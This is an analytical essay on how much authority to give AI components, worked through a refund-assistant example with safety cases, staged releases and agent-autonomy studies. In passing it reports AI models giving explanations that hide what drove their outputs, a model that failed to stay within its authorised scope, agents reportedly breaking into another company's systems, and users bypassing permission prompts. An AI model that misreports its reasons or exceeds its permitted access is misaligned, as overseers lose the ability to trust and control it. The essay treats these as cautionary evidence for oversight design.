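The shop has to log all 9,500 decisions because nobody knows at the time which ones are wrong. Each entry needs a copy of the order record because the courier may later correct the status, and the refusal would then look inexplicable. It also needs the version numbers because, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, the system inspected one week may not be the one running the next. The component must not be able to edit the log.

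The entry does not include the model's own account of its reasons. If an employee asked the model in April why it had refused, it would give a plausible answer that might not match what had determined the output. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged example questions so that the right answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, but an explanation written afterwards is still weaker evidence than a record made at the time.

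The shop also has to name the people who answer for each part of the decision.

| Person | Answers for | Can |
|---|---|---|
| Dana Whitlock, head of customer service | The assistant's role, its decisions and the reply to the customer | Narrow the role or stop the assistant |
| Piotr Lis, reviewer | His own decision on the complaint | Reverse a refusal and order payment |
| Joan Abara, engineer | The prompt, the checks and the log | Restore an earlier version |
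| The supplier's contact, named in the contract | Notice of model changes and information about known faults | Keep the old version available |
| Martin Rowe, managing director | Whether Whitlock has enough staff and money | Hire reviewers or accept fewer automatic decisions |

Whitlock has the final say, and the customer needs to know only her name. Lis does not answer for the original refusal, which he never saw.

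When the complaint arrives, Lis looks at the courier's photograph, sees the wrong door and pays the $85. Whitlock writes to tell the customer that the assistant had relied on the delivery status and had not seen the photograph. Abara then searches the log for other refusals in which a customer disputed a recorded delivery, and finds 31 that month. Lis rereads them, which costs $93 at $3 each, and finds nine were wrong. The shop pays those nine customers too, though none of them had complained.

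Whitlock also wants to send every disputed delivery to a reviewer to prevent further errors. She first has to check how many there are, because a remedy can cause a new problem. In Cranefield and Oren's fictional earthquake response, an operator orders extra mapping flights after a robot meets an uncharted obstacle, and postpones the drones' maintenance to make time for them. Several drones fail a few days later. If there were 400 disputed deliveries a month, the reviewers could handle them within their 1,500 spare checks, but they would have less time for everything else.

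When the shop wrongly pays a refund, it needs the same log entry plus the payment reference. The shop will probably find the error only through the reviewers' random checks. Suppose Lis concludes that a customer who received $60 for a cracked kettle made the story up. He may be mistaken, so before the shop tries to recover the money, it owes the customer an explanation and a chance to have someone else reconsider the decision.

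## Deciding whether a component may be deployed in a role

The refund shop has a role statement, operating conditions, payment limits, two reviewers and a named owner. Its managers still have to decide whether these are enough for the assistant to go live. The argument below combines the requirements into five premises. It is a synthesis, and no standard prescribes it in this form. An organisation may deploy a component in a role if:

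1. People can recognise a breach of the role.
2. For each unacceptable outcome within the component's reach, either an enforced limit blocks it or evidence shows that it is rare enough.
3. Someone can notice a fault and step in before the harm is done.
4. A named party answers for what the component does.
5. The remaining harm is smaller than under the available alternatives, including a narrower role.

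All five must hold, because meeting one does not make up for failing another. Naming an owner, for example, does not make a dangerous outcome less likely. The decision applies to one role under one set of operating conditions, so a component that fails may still pass in a narrower role.

### Objections to the premises

A role may be easy to check only because it leaves out what matters. The shop can check its records to see whether the assistant paid more than $200, but an assistant that refused every honest customer would never breach the role statement. To test the statement, the shop could ask two employees who did not write it to review 50 of last year's worst outcomes. For each outcome, they would decide separately whether the assistant breached its role, made an error within it or did nothing wrong. The statement is too vague if they often disagree, and it leaves too much out if they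 agree that the assistant did nothing wrong in many of these cases.

The second premise covers only outcomes that somebody has thought of. The National Academies note that many learned systems work in open worlds, where they meet new things even within their operating conditions. They suggest having several teams write requirements independently and treating close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. The shop could have two teams list bad outcomes in the same way. Suppose one team lists 20 and the other lists 15, with 12 in common. The second team found 60% of the first team's outcomes. If it also found about 60% of all possible bad outcomes, there are about 25 in total. Together the teams listed 23, so they missed about two. The number missed is probably higher, because colleagues tend to overlook the same things. Enforced limits help with these unknown cases, since a daily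 cap limits the loss from refunds whatever caused it.

A supervisor who is able to step in may still not notice the fault. In Anthropic's study of programmers, only 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command. The shop can test its own staff by planting faults without warning and timing how long they take to stop the payments. It should then compare the slowest response, not the average, with the time a real fault would take to do unacceptable harm. If a single error can do that harm within seconds, no one can intervene in time, and the role passes only if an enforced limit makes the error harmless.

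Naming a responsible person does not prevent harm by itself and may only provide someone to blame. The evidence for the fourth premise therefore has to show that the person has the power to act. It should show that Dana Whitlock, the head of customer service, has accepted the role statement in writing and can stop the assistant without anyone's permission. It should also show that, in a trial complaint, she can trace a refusal and get the customer repaid.

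Managers can rig the comparison in the fifth premise by choosing a poor alternative. Almost any software looks good next to two reviewers facing 10,000 requests a month. The shop should also consider a program that pays every claim up to $200, which would make fewer errors than the assistant if fewer than 2% of claims were false. The comparison must show who bears the harm, because the shop loses money when it pays a false claim, but the customer does when it refuses a valid one.

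### Recording the argument in an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports each claim. For the third premise, the shop might claim that its staff can stop a fault within two days, and offer five drills as evidence. The argument would be that the reviewers did not know about the drills and that the slowest drill took two days. Writing this down exposes the weak point that real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

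*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method, developed at the University of York, for building such a case for a learned component. The stages are shown here for a component that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car.

1. **Scoping.** Engineers work out what the whole car needs from the component. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
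2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this into something they can measure, such as placing a person within 5 pixels of the true position and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose.
3. **Data.** They specify and collect images from all times of day, and divide them into sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train the model and test it with the first two sets.
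5. **Verification.** Engineers check the model against the safety requirements with the third set.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model in the car, test the two together, and monitor the assumptions behind the case. If the model is only for daylight and the light fades, the car returns control to the driver.

The deployment stage allows for mistakes by the model. In one example, a model needs to be only 80% accurate on single images because the car uses the majority result from several consecutive images. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But if a van partly hides a pedestrian, all five images may mislead the model in the same way, so engineers should measure the majority's accuracy instead of calculating it from the single-image accuracy.

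AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly components trained once on labelled examples. Others have to decide how much risk is acceptable and what the whole system requires, and the component's safety case assumes those decisions are correct. Applying AMLAS also takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a car's emergency braking, reports 34 evidence documents. A shop with $9,500 a month at stake could reasonably produce fewer documents.

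Some of the evidence needed for a safety case may not exist. The National Academies conclude that learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical systems, because the statistical methods behind them give too little weight to rare events. They want components that maintain a verified accuracy in all their operating conditions. One approach is to divide those conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and collect training data until the component meets a separate target in each. A separate team would collect its own data for verification.

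Engineers also currently lack a dependable way to detect unfamiliar inputs. They can test a detector only on kinds of novelty they already know. The National Academies therefore call for an "outer loop", in which engineers find new cases while the system is in use, collect data on them and retrain the component. Some of the evidence for an assurance case is available only after release, which is a good reason to release a component gradually.

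### A language model that makes safety decisions in a plant

Suppose a chemical company wants a language model to decide when to shut down a reactor. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) concludes that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants, because AI may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with partner agencies in the US and six other countries.

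The first premise may be easy to meet if the rule is to shut down above a certain pressure, because anyone can check the pressure record for a breach. But a conventional safety switch can apply the same rule, so the language model fails the fifth premise. If the decision depends on weighing many faint signals, the company has to show that the model almost never misses a real danger, but will have few real emergencies to test it on. The third premise is also doubtful, since CISA and its partners warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The fourth can be met, because the agencies hold people responsible for safety, but meeting it does not resolve the problems with the others.

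The guidance gives no measurements to support its judgement, and models have improved since December 2025. A better model would still have to outperform a safety switch that engineers have already tested. The case for deploying it would be stronger if it could order an extra shutdown but never prevent one. If it then missed a danger, the plant would be as safe as it was without the model, provided operators had not come to rely on it. False alarms would still interrupt production and distract the operators.

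A learned component might pass in a narrower role. The agencies give the example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, meant to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The main risk they list is replacing equipment too early. They recommend sending data from the control network to such a system without giving it permanent access to that network. The plant would also need to know what share of the warnings are false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 generators are about to fail, and the system flags 9 of them and 5% of the healthy ones. Only about 15% of its warnings would be correct, and the maintenance staff might start to ignore them.

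### Aligning an aircraft with the runway

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. The US Federal Aviation Administration published the study but has not adopted it as policy. Cameras on the nose and both wings feed three neural networks. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle relative to the centreline. A flight computer combines the estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. Because a failure could be catastrophic, the study assumes the most demanding level of assurance.

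A breach is easy to define here, since engineers can compare each estimate with the aircraft's true position. The second premise is harder. Paul and colleagues argue for safety from three properties: intent (the specified behaviour is what people want), correctness (the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions) and innocuity (nothing beyond the specification has an unacceptable effect). Nobody can trace parts of a neural network to particular requirements, so Paul and colleagues instead require engineers to identify each way the component could fail and handle it in the component or in the systems that use its output.

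A network cannot detect that its own estimate is wrong, so the flight computer has to raise an alarm when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This check would miss an error that the networks share, for instance if wet tarmac skewed all their estimates in the same way. Even when the check works, at ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres a second would travel 30 metres before the alarm. A pilot could then take over, but the study also covers a version with no pilot, and an alarm alone would not steer that aircraft.

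The network in the study learned from simulated images of one runway, taken from the right wing of a small aircraft. Its mean squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in daylight and 15.7 at night. Restricting the system to daylight would narrow its role, but these images would still provide little evidence of how it performs on other runways. Paul and colleagues leave open how to measure such a network's probability of failure and how to test whether its data represent real conditions. Until someone can do both, the system does not meet the second premise for routine landings.

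The verdict could be different in an emergency. Paul and colleagues mention Helios Airways Flight 522, whose pilots became incapacitated in 2005. If the only alternative is a crash, even a system that failed in one landing out of ten would save lives. The aircraft would need an enforced limit that kept the system from engaging while a pilot was able to land.

### A chatbot that gives advice on anything

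An open-ended advice chatbot answers whatever people ask, from tax questions to what to do about chest pain. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from a component and the explicit requirements that developers can test. In open settings, they consider it very hard to write even a credible set of requirements, let alone a complete one. "Give good advice" is hard to turn into testable requirements because the same advice, such as telling someone with chest pain to rest, could be sensible or fatal depending on facts the person never mentioned.

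The company can't measure how often the chatbot breaches its role if its experts can't agree on what a breach is. It could test this by having two doctors separately read the same 200 medical replies. Suppose each doctor marks 20 replies as bad advice, but only 10 are the same. The doctors agree on 180 of the 200 replies, or 90%, but mostly because neither of them marked 170. Of the 30 replies that at least one of them marked, they agree on only a third.

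More specific rules would help, because two doctors would probably agree on whether a reply named a dose of a prescription drug, or failed to recommend urgent care to someone with chest pain. But each rule covers only a small part of what people ask.

Other premises are also hard to establish for the chatbot. A spending cap can't prevent the harm, which comes from someone acting on the text. The company may read the reply only afterwards, if at all, and the user often can't judge it. The company can at least answer for the advice, as Air Canada had to. The fifth premise might favour the chatbot if people would otherwise get no advice, but the company would have to compare what people do with and without the chatbot. A chatbot could therefore pass for particular topics with testable rules, but not as a general adviser. Companies have released general chatbots anyway, so users have to judge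 much of the advice themselves.

### When bounded parts combine

Suppose the shop adds a complaints assistant that may send a free replacement worth up to $200 for a faulty item. A customer whose $180 coffee machine arrived cracked asks the refund assistant for a refund and the complaints assistant for a new machine, and gets both. Each assistant stayed within its role, but together they gave the customer $360 in cash and goods for a $180 machine.

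The World Economic Forum warns that a system of several agents can breach a company's policies even if every part is certified, and recommends treating agents that work together as a single deployment when authorising them. Its rule that an agent cannot pass on authority it does not hold would not have prevented the double compensation, because neither assistant called the other. The shop needs to cap the total compensation for each order, and both assistants' software must check and update that total before acting. Daily caps also add up, so if the shop allows $20,000 in refunds and $15,000 in replacements, it could lose $35,000 a day.

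Components can also block each other. If the refund assistant waits for the complaints assistant to close a case, and the complaints assistant waits for the refund decision, the customer gets nothing. Two assistants that use the same supplier's model may also share its weaknesses, so a message that fools one may well fool the other.

Separate AMLAS cases for the two assistants could miss the double payment, because each would take the wider system's requirements as given. The shop therefore has to retest the five premises for the combination whenever it adds a component that acts on the same orders.

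### Releasing in stages

A staged release exposes only a few people to a component until evidence justifies exposing more. The World Economic Forum advises starting with work where errors do little damage and can be reversed, and requiring new evidence before each expansion. The shop's plan might look like this.

| Stage | Who can be affected | Move on if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody, because the shop only records the assistant's answers | The assistant makes at most 40 errors on 1,500 random requests | Not applicable |
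| Internal users | Employees who have bought from the shop | Employees try to make it breach its role and fail, and staff can stop it and cancel its access | It breaches its role |
| Low-value cases | Customers claiming up to $50, with a cap of $3,000 a day | Two months pass without a breach, and staff stop every planted fault within two days | It breaches its role, or errors in the reviewers' checks double |
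| Wider use | Customers claiming up to $200, with a cap of $20,000 a day | Not applicable | Either of these happens, or the supplier changes the model |

During silent running, the shop pays every small claim while the assistant processes the same requests, but its decisions are not carried out. The limit of 40 errors allows for chance variation. An assistant with a true error rate of 2% would pass about 97% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 4% would pass less than 1% of the time.

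The count also depends on the reviewers' judgement. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal photographs in which a model's errors fell by 30% after specialists settled the correct answers by discussion instead of majority vote. The shop's reviewers should therefore discuss the cases where they disagree with the assistant.

Success at one stage is limited evidence of success at the next. Employees aren't typical customers, and someone planning a fraud has more reason to claim $200 than $50. The early stages also involve too few requests to reveal rare failures, as the rule of three shows.

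Reversing a deployment requires a working fallback. If the shop sent every request to the reviewers, a long queue would soon form. It could instead pay all small claims for a few days, within the daily cap, unless it had stopped the assistant because of fraud.

### The refund assistant's verdict

Furniture fails because the assistant gets 10% of those claims wrong. That leaves 8,900 small requests a month. Suppose 300 of these fall outside the operating conditions or lead the assistant to return "refer". Reviewers would then handle 900 requests, and the assistant would decide 8,600.

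Suppose silent running produces 30 errors in 1,500 requests, or 2%, as expected. Of the 1,500 claims, 75 were false. The assistant approved 15 of these and refused the other 60, along with 15 honest claims, so one in five of its 75 refusals was wrong. The overall error rate doesn't show this because most claims are honest and the assistant approves nearly all of them. With only 75 refusals, the true share of wrong refusals could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 30%, but even 12% is above the 8.6% at which a reviewer's check pays for itself.

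In a month, the assistant would refuse about 430 of the 8,600 requests. The table compares three ways of handling them. As before, we assume that reviewers catch 80% of errors, wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions and cost $3 per check.

| Option | False claims paid | Honest claims refused | Cost of errors and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | 430 | 0 | $21,500 |
| Assistant decides alone | 86 | 86 | $8,600 |
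| Assistant approves alone, reviewer decides refusals | About 89 | About 17 | About $6,600 |

The third option is best under the fifth premise, although paying every claim is kinder to honest customers. The shop should therefore let the assistant approve claims alone but send every proposed refusal to a reviewer before the customer hears about it. Reviewing these refusals and the other 900 requests takes 1,330 of the reviewers' 1,500 spare checks.

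The narrower role also meets the other premises. The shop's records show any breach, as long as the payment software adds up all refunds on the same order. The daily cap limits the damage from false approvals, as does the rule that money returns to the original card or account. Whitlock is responsible for the assistant and can stop it.

Supervision is the weakest part, because the reviewers have only 170 checks a month left for approvals. They would normally receive about 14 proposed refusals a day, so staff should notice within a day or two if a fault made the assistant approve everything and the refusals stopped. A slower change, such as a new false story that the assistant tends to accept, could go unnoticed for months. The shop can accept that risk for claims up to $200, but it should not raise the limit until it has more time to check approvals.

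## What assistants gain and lose when the role is widened

Because the refund shop's assistant has a narrow role, furniture customers have to wait for a reviewer, and so does anyone whose claim the assistant would refuse. The assistant also can't ask for a photograph of a broken kettle or write to the courier, even when that would settle the claim. The shop could widen the role by giving the assistant more cases or more actions, or by requiring approval less often. Any of these changes would save staff time but make the assistant's behaviour harder to predict.

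### Advice from 2024

In December 2024, Anthropic advised developers to look for the simplest solution and add complexity only when needed. It said that a single call to a model, with a few examples and some relevant documents, would be enough for many applications. It recommended workflows for well-defined tasks, because they give predictable and consistent results, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps. Anthropic warned that agents cost more and that their errors could compound, so developers should test them extensively in a sandbox. It also described stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of steps, as a common way to keep control.

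The same guide calls customer support a promising use for agents, partly because software can issue refunds and partly because a company can count how many problems its customers consider resolved. Some suppliers charge only for successful resolutions. Counting resolutions this way would mislead the refund shop, because an assistant that paid every claim would satisfy nearly all customers, including those who made false claims.

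A refund request is a fairly well-defined task, so the guide's general advice suggests a workflow, although its example suggests an agent. Routing, one of the guide's designs, is a compromise. A model sorts the incoming messages, and code sends refund requests, technical problems and general questions to separate processes, each with its own prompt and tools. The shop could then handle more kinds of message without letting the model choose the steps for any of them.

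Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide, keeps the distinction between workflows and agents. *Building an internal agent* describes a project at the company Imprint. Its author began the project convinced that a model with tools could handle workflows of any complexity. The author still believes this but no longer thinks it is a good solution, because ordinary software solves some problems more simply, cheaply and quickly. Imprint's system now supports both workflows run by a model and workflows run by ordinary software.

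### What companies let their agents do in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) that most companies deploying agents in 2025 gave them little freedom. Between April and November of that year, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or in a pilot. Sixty of these 86 respondents reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened. Of these, 68% reported at most ten steps, and 47% reported fewer than five.

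In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had fixed the order of the steps beforehand, so most of these "agents" were workflows in Anthropic's sense. One that handles insurance approvals for medical treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model has freedom only within each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such a plan. That agent moves programs to a new version of Spark, a data-processing system, and works in a sandbox where automatic tests check the code before anyone uses it.

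The teams said they had deliberately given up capability in exchange for control. Six gave their agents read-only access to data. One of these agents diagnoses faults in a live service and proposes a repair, which engineers then carry out. Another team wrote its own functions around its production tools, and its agent can call only those functions, not the tools themselves. Besides limiting agents for safety, teams capped the number of steps to keep waiting times down.

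The agents were still useful under these restrictions. Two-thirds of the survey respondents could accept response times of minutes or longer, and interviewed teams said that an agent taking minutes was still ten times as fast as a person. Among respondents who had compared their agent with other software or with human workers, 83% preferred the agent. However, they had built the agents themselves, and The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight* notes that the study gives no concrete figures for productivity gains.

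The value of a ten-step limit also depends on the person who intervenes. If that person approves without reading, as many Claude Code users seem to, the limit does little except slow the agent down.

### When a better model breaks the product

Pan and colleagues report that replacing a model with a newer one can break a working agent, because the team has fitted its prompts, tests and surrounding code to the old model's behavior. Some teams therefore run the old model alongside the new one. This complicates any plan to widen a role with each new model. The evidence comes from interviews and includes only one named case, an assistant for software development, so it does not show how often the problem occurs.

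The same worry influenced how teams built their products. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without training them further. Teams said that further training took a lot of work and would have to be repeated whenever the supplier changed the model, whereas adjusting a prompt took less time. The refund shop has reason to repeat its tests even when a supplier announces that its new model is more accurate.

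### How far the study reaches

Pan and colleagues found their participants largely through professional networks and events about agents, and the interviewed teams worked mainly in the Americas. Some companies' policies kept them from taking part. Respondents could skip any question, so many percentages rest on far fewer than 86 systems: 31 for the methods of evaluation, for example, and 29 for the greatest challenge in development. (When the machine-learning conference ICML listed *Measuring Agents in Production* in 2026, the abstract gave the number surveyed as 86 and left out the other responses.)

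The more serious limitation is that the study deliberately examined successful systems. It can show that agents in service tended to have tight limits, but not that the limits made them succeed, because nobody counted how many tightly limited agents failed. When the survey responses include prototypes and research systems, agents take more steps before a person intervenes. This may be because companies tightened the limits before release, as Pan and colleagues believe, or because the prototypes with looser limits were for different tasks.

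The models have also changed since the interviews, when the leading ones included Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Newer figures differ between finance and programming. Almost none of the financial firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey reported agents with broad autonomy, whereas many Claude Code sessions now start with a classifier approving the commands. Programmers can test and undo most of what an agent does, which may explain why they have adopted autonomous agents faster than financial firms.

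### Tools and agents

The argument about how much freedom to give AI is older than today's language models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished a tool from an agent. Both begin by calculating which action would best serve some goal. A tool then displays that action, its likely results and the alternatives so that a person can decide what to do, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes better than most people can but leaves the driver free to ignore them. He thought far more capable AI could work the same way, and that this would be safer.

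In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler extended the idea from one tool to many. He argued that a collection of AI services, each with a limited task, could provide very broad capabilities without a single agent that pursues long-term goals. If that is right, keeping each role narrow sacrifices little capability, because another service can do whatever the first one leaves out. A narrow role is also easier to verify, because the shop can trace every path through its refund workflow.

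This argument is weakest when the shop has more decisions than its reviewers can check. A tool in Karnofsky's sense would recommend 9,500 decisions a month to two reviewers who have time for 1,500 of them. To keep up, the reviewers would have to accept most recommendations unread, and the tool would then be deciding those claims without oversight. Control can also significantly reduce how much agents get done, as it did when computer-using agents failed to complete tasks under CaMeL. And a collection of narrow services still needs someone to check their combined decisions, or the shop may compensate the same customer twice.

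Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents. A system that waits for a person is slower than one that acts, so a company that removes the person gains an advantage over its competitors. Branwen also expected agents to become more capable than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

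Many Claude Code users behave as Branwen predicted and bypass the permission prompts. The systems that Pan and colleagues studied fit the prediction less well, because most had strict limits and their builders still preferred them to the alternatives. But those alternatives were people and older software, which are slow, rather than a competitor's less restricted agent. If a rival shop started paying refunds of any size within seconds, this shop would find its $200 refund limit harder to defend.

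### Whether better models should get wider roles

A limit that made sense for one model may be too tight for the next. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake in about 90% of cases. A new model that gets 99.9% of steps right could take 100 steps with the same chance of making no mistakes. A shop that kept the ten-step limit would be paying people to interrupt work that was nearly always correct.

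However, the remaining errors can do more damage. Suppose a better model halves the refund assistant's errors from 190 a month to 95, and the shop responds by raising the limit from $200 to $2,000. If the average error then costs $500 instead of $50, the monthly loss rises from $9,500 to $47,500. Longer runs have a similar problem, because a mistake in the third of 100 steps can affect the remaining 97 before anyone sees it.

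More capable models may also fail in ways that an accuracy score does not measure. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A company that wants to widen a model's role therefore has to measure both how well the model does the task and whether it takes actions that nobody permitted.

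OpenAI may have become less tolerant of overstepping after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the decision does not show that newer models overstep more often than older ones. A model that tends to exceed its authority may also still be fit for some roles. In the refund workflow, this tendency would have little effect because the model can return only three words and the payment software rejects anything above $200. It would matter a great deal in an agent with access to the shop's email, supplier contracts and customer database.

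### Adjusting reliance to measured performance

A system can adjust a model's role as it runs, relying on the model more when its contributions turn out well and less when they turn out badly. Samani and Atkeson report two such systems, BORA and CALIPER, which both help researchers choose experiments.

*Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)* (Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) adds a language model to Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for finding the best settings when each experiment is expensive. A statistical program predicts the results of untried experiments, estimates its uncertainty, and uses both to choose the next experiment. It uses the language model only when progress stalls. If the program's average uncertainty is above half of the highest level it has reached, the language model proposes experiments itself. If it is between 30% and 50%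 of that level, the language model may only choose two of the program's five best candidates. Below 30%, the program continues alone.

The model also has to earn its turns. After each contribution, BORA gives it a score:

- 1 if one of its experiments beat the best result so far
- 1 / (1 + e^(−r)) if none did, where r is the relative shortfall, so that r = −0.4 for a result 40% below the best

BORA's trust in the model is the average of its last three scores, starting from an optimistic 0.9. The higher the trust, the shorter the stall before the program consults the model.

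In a search over ten ingredients, for example, BORA initially waits for seven steps without enough progress. If the model's first suggestion falls 40% short, it scores about 0.4, and trust drops from 0.9 to 0.65. BORA multiplies this drop of 0.25 by 15 and rounds the result to four steps, so it then waits for eleven. The scoring is lenient, since a mixture that produced nothing would still score 0.27.

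Cissé and colleagues tested BORA on six problems, each with a budget of 105 experiments. In one, the aim was to find the mixture of ten chemicals that produces the most hydrogen. A statistical model trained on 1,119 real experiments simulated the results. BORA's best mixture was up to 67% better than the best one found by the language model working alone, which started well but then stopped improving.

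BORA also did significantly better than HypBO, which starts with expert beliefs about where to look and never revises them. It beat ColaBO, a similar method, on five of the six problems, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.20). These comparisons don't isolate the trust rule, because BORA also differs from both methods in how it chooses its first experiments. In most of the comparisons, a language model wrote the "expert" beliefs.

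*CALIPER* (Chen, Ban and Fu, 2026), the design-search program mentioned earlier, can look for a molecule that is both soluble and suitable as a drug. A language model predicts how well every candidate will meet each goal. As measurements arrive, the program compares how well three methods would have predicted them: taking the model's predictions at face value, weighting them by the model's stated confidence, or ignoring them. It then shifts its reliance towards whichever method works best for each goal.

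The table compares CALIPER with two fixed policies on three sets of real molecules. A higher score means the search found a better range of molecules.

| Data set | Never use the model | Always use the model | CALIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL (solubility in water) | 0.716 | 0.726 | 0.725 |
| FreeSolv (attraction to water) | 0.622 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| Lipophilicity (attraction to fat) | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.931 |

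Most of these differences are too small to mean much, because each figure averages only five runs. The exception is FreeSolv, where always using the model clearly hurt results and CALIPER avoided that harm. CALIPER could at best tie the search without the model there, since that search had already found the best possible set. Its benefit on real molecules is therefore mainly protection against bad advice from the model.

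The protection is incomplete. Chen and colleagues also ran artificial tests in which every prediction was misleading. A search that ignored the predictions scored 0.436, one that always used them scored 0.392, and one that used CALIPER's method of tracking each adviser's record scored 0.426. Tracking removed more than three-quarters of the damage, but some remained because the program had to follow some bad advice before it could detect that the advice was bad.

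Two other results from Chen and colleagues are reasons to be cautious about widening a model's role because of its reputation. On the solubility data, the model tended to be more confident where its predictions were further off, so its confidence would have been a poor guide to when to trust it. On lipophilicity, a more capable version from the same supplier made larger errors than the cheaper model they mainly used.

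The refund shop gets too little feedback to adjust reliance this quickly. After the deployment decision, its reviewers can check 170 approvals a month, and about 1% of approvals are wrong. They would expect to catch one or two errors in a typical month and about three if the error rate doubled. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the shop would have to combine many months of checks before it changed the limit.

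A bad suggestion also uses up only one of BORA's 105 experiments. The shop can afford to learn by trial and error when a mistake costs $50, but not when one mistake could cost more than the assistant saves in a year.

### Three designs for the refund shop

The shop can estimate what a wider role is worth by comparing three designs over a month. The savings are what it would otherwise pay people to do the same work, and each wrong decision costs $50. For simplicity, we leave out the furniture problem and the reviewers' checks on refusals.

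The **narrow workflow** decides only clear-cut claims, such as claims for parcels that the courier lists as lost. It handles 5,500 cases a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong. The **bounded agent** decides all 9,500 claims up to $200 and gets 2% wrong. It may look up tracking records or ask for photographs in any order, but it works within the payment limits. The **open agent** handles all 10,000 requests with no enforced limits and also gets 2% wrong. It can write to customers and couriers, change orders and offer compensation, so it saves $5 a case instead of $4.

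| | Narrow workflow | Bounded agent | Open agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a month | 5,500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Saved per case | $4 | $4 | $5 |
| Total saved | $22,000 | $38,000 | $50,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 27.5 | 190 | 200 |
| Cost of wrong decisions | $1,375 | $9,500 | $10,000 |
| Net gain | $20,625 | $28,500 | $40,000, before rare failures |

The bounded agent takes on as many cases as the shop's present assistant, which is a workflow, and has the same error rate. The calculation therefore includes no benefit from the agent choosing its own steps. The agent beats the narrow workflow only because it takes on 4,000 more cases, which save $16,000 and add about 162 errors that cost $8,125.

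That result assumes a wrong decision costs $50. If it cost more than about $98, the narrow workflow would be the better choice. Wrongly refusing a refund could well cost that much, because an honest customer who is refused may never buy from the shop again.

The average error rate also doesn't show which cases are worth adding. When a case saves $4 and an error costs $50, the assistant should take the case only if its error rate is below 8%. The extra 4,000 cases average about 4%, assuming the bounded agent does as well as the workflow on the clear-cut ones. But some groups among them may have much higher error rates, as furniture did at 10%.

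### What the open agent has to prove

The open agent looks $11,500 a month better than the bounded one, but it can also fail on a scale that the payment limits would otherwise prevent. Suppose it believes a forged recall notice and refunds all 2,000 customers who bought a $100 heater, at a cost of $200,000. If q is the chance of such a failure in any one case, the open agent is the better choice only if

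$40,000 − 10,000 × q × $200,000 > $28,500

which means that q must be below about 1 in 174,000.

By the rule of three, the shop would need about 522,000 cases without such a failure to be 95% confident of that. At 10,000 cases a month, this would take 52 months, or more than four years. The same answer comes from a shorter formula:

months of clean traffic = 3 × cost of a failure / monthly advantage

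With the shop's figures, this is 3 × $200,000 / $11,500, or about 52. The formula shows how much each assumption matters.

| Change to the assumptions | Open agent's monthly advantage | Failures must be rarer than | Months of clean traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11,500 | 1 in 174,000 | 52 |
| The open agent saves $4 a case, like the others | $1,500 | 1 in 1.3 million | 400 |
| Its errors on claims above $200 cost $400 each | $8,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 75 |
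| Its error rate falls to 1% | $16,500 | 1 in 121,000 | 36 |
| Both agents' error rates fall to 1% | $11,750 | 1 in 170,000 | 51 |
| A rare failure costs $20,000 | $11,500 | 1 in 17,400 | 5 |

The extra dollar saved per case accounts for $10,000 of the open agent's $11,500 advantage, but it is also one of the least certain figures. If customers disputed the agent's letters, or staff spent time correcting the orders it changed, that saving could disappear, and the shop would need 33 years of clean traffic.

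Fewer ordinary errors are a weak reason to remove the limits, though they may be a good reason to let the bounded agent decide more kinds of claim. If a new model halved the open agent's error rate, the shop would still need three years. It could also put the same model in the bounded agent, and the gap between the two would then hardly change.

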